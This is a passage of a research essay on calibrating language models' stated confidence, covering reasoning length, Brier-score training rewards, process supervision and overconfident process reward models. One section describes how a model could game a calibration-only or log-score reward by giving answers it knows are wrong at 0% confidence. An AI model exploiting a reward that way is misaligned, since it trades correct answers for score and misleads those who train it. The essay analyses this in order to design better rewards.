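*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an advantage for reasoning models, whose stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy, compared with 0.48 for other models. But the two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the cause. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Thinking Out Loud* that reasoning models answer "I don't know" less often on factual tests, so a model can state its confidence more accurately and still abstain less often.

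### When longer reasoning makes models too sure

Several studies have found that extra reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning improved calibration whenever it also improved accuracy. When accuracy did not improve, deeper reasoning mostly moved answers into the highest confidence bands.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning consistently made the models more overconfident. Recent reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, while a system that could search for evidence reached 89.3%. Longer reasoning can't supply missing evidence, just as the journalist could not have worked out the traffic counts by thinking for longer.

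In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. Solving it often improved calibration. On logic problems, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that a small Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with about 128 tokens of reasoning to 0.015 with about 2,048. The results don't support the paper's claim that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length, which is impossible with calibration errors that low. The test had only 47 questions.

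Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the probabilities of the answer's tokens less well calibrated, but it improved calibration in all 16 comparisons when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated attempts agreed. A likely reason is that the model usually settles on an answer before its chain of thought ends, and then gives that answer a high probability because it is more or less copying what it has just written.

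### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of hoping that reasoning will improve calibration, a developer can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by subtracting a Brier term from the usual reward for a right answer. If the model states a confidence q, the reward is:

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

Let p be the real chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then:

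p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, about 0.43 for stating 95%, and 0.45 for stating 50%. A model that states p has an expected reward of p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

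If training rewarded only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. The reward for right answers removes this incentive, but it would not if the developer replaced the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A model that honestly reported a 50% chance of being right would then expect a reward of 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

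Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty.

| Training reward | Model analyses its uncertainty | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
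|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward affected calibration much more than the analysis did. In the first row, the model got 37% of its answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the other tests, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. Rewarding only right answers increased that error, while the Brier term roughly halved it to 0.21, which is still large.

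The Brier reward is a form of outcome supervision because it depends only on the final answer and its stated confidence. A developer can therefore improve calibration a great deal without grading any steps or recording anyone at work.

### Confidence partway through

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), comes closest to comparing process with outcome supervision. They stopped a 7-billion-parameter model at several points in its reasoning, made it answer several times from each point, and counted how often it was right. A probe, a small network that takes the model's activations as input, estimated the chance of a right answer from each point. They then rewarded the model for right answers and for how well the probe's estimates matched the results, either at the end or along the way.

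They tried a Brier term and a "margin", which rewards the model when the probe's confidence is higher at promising points than at unpromising ones. The table gives calibration errors on three sets of competition problems.

| Confidence reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| Brier term at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier term along the way | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
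| Margin at the end | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Margin along the way | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Both kinds of reward gave better calibration when applied along the way than at the end. A Brier term at the end gave worse calibration than no confidence reward at all. This seems to contradict Damani and colleagues, but their argument for honesty assumes that the model chooses the number it states, whereas here the probe supplied it. Wang and colleagues also tested Damani and colleagues' original method, in which the model writes its own confidences. On five sets of mathematics problems, its calibration error was 0.189, against 0.130 for ordinary reward training. This comparison is also imperfect, because the probe supplied the confidences for the ordinary model.

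The margin reward also affected how the model wrote. When training rewarded only right answers, the model used self-correcting phrases much less often in its reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems. With the margin reward, it used them about as often as before training, even though nothing in the reward referred to them.

*DualStake* (2026) shows that calibrating the intermediate stages isn't always enough. Its models searched for evidence and gave separate confidence estimates for the evidence and the answer. Rewarding calibration only for the evidence left a calibration error of 0.463, compared with 0.172 when rewarding it only for the answer. Rewarding both gave the best balance of calibration and accuracy.

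These rewards all concern confidence, whereas ordinary process supervision rewards correct steps. There seems to be no published test of whether rewarding correct steps improves calibration. I don't expect it to do so reliably, because a correct step earns the same reward whether the model had good grounds for it or guessed.

### Overconfident graders

Process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution, can be badly calibrated too. Many developers read their scores as the chance that the solution will end in a right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) checked such scores in *Know What You Don't Know* by having six models continue partial solutions many times and counting how often the final answer was right.

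The scores were usually too high. For one leading process reward model, calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH problems and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. One reason is that the score doesn't depend on which model will finish the solution, even though a weak model may fail from a point where a strong one would succeed.

Overconfidence matters little when a developer only wants to pick the best of several solutions, because the ranking can be right even if every score is too high. It matters more when the score determines how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is:

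log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, seven attempts are enough. But if each attempt's real chance of success is only 0.1, seven attempts have just a 52% chance of producing at least one success, and the developer would need 44.

Park and colleagues retrained the grader's final layer on the measured success rates, which reduced its calibration error on AIME problems to below 0.10 for all six models. They then used the grader's scores to decide how many attempts, up to 64, a small Llama model should make at each MATH problem. With the original scores, the Llama model made about one attempt per problem and got 23% right. With the corrected scores, it made 64% of the maximum number of attempts and got 46% right, close to the 48% it got by making all 64 attempts at every problem.

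Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) propose another way to correct a grader in *Distributional Process Reward Models*. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labelled examples were enough to reduce a grader's calibration error on individual steps from 0.073 to 0.011. But a calibrated grader doesn't make the model it grades calibrated unless the training also rewards that model for confidence that matches its accuracy.

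### Whose doubts?

None of these studies compared the calibration of a model trained on finished text with that of one trained on process records. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which fine-tuned models to state a confidence with each answer. Calibration was weaker when the confidence examples came only from correct responses than when they also came from wrong ones. Finished text has a similar bias, since authors remove most of the errors they notice.

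Real process records would include more errors and doubts, but the doubts would reflect gaps in their authors' knowledge. The journalist wasn't sure whether a lane had been closed in 2019. A model's training data might have covered the closure but not the number of vehicles that used the bridge. If the model imitated the journalist, it would express doubt about the lane and state the number with confidence. Process records could teach a model how to express a specific doubt, but learning when to express one also requires feedback on the model's own answers, which the Brier reward provides.
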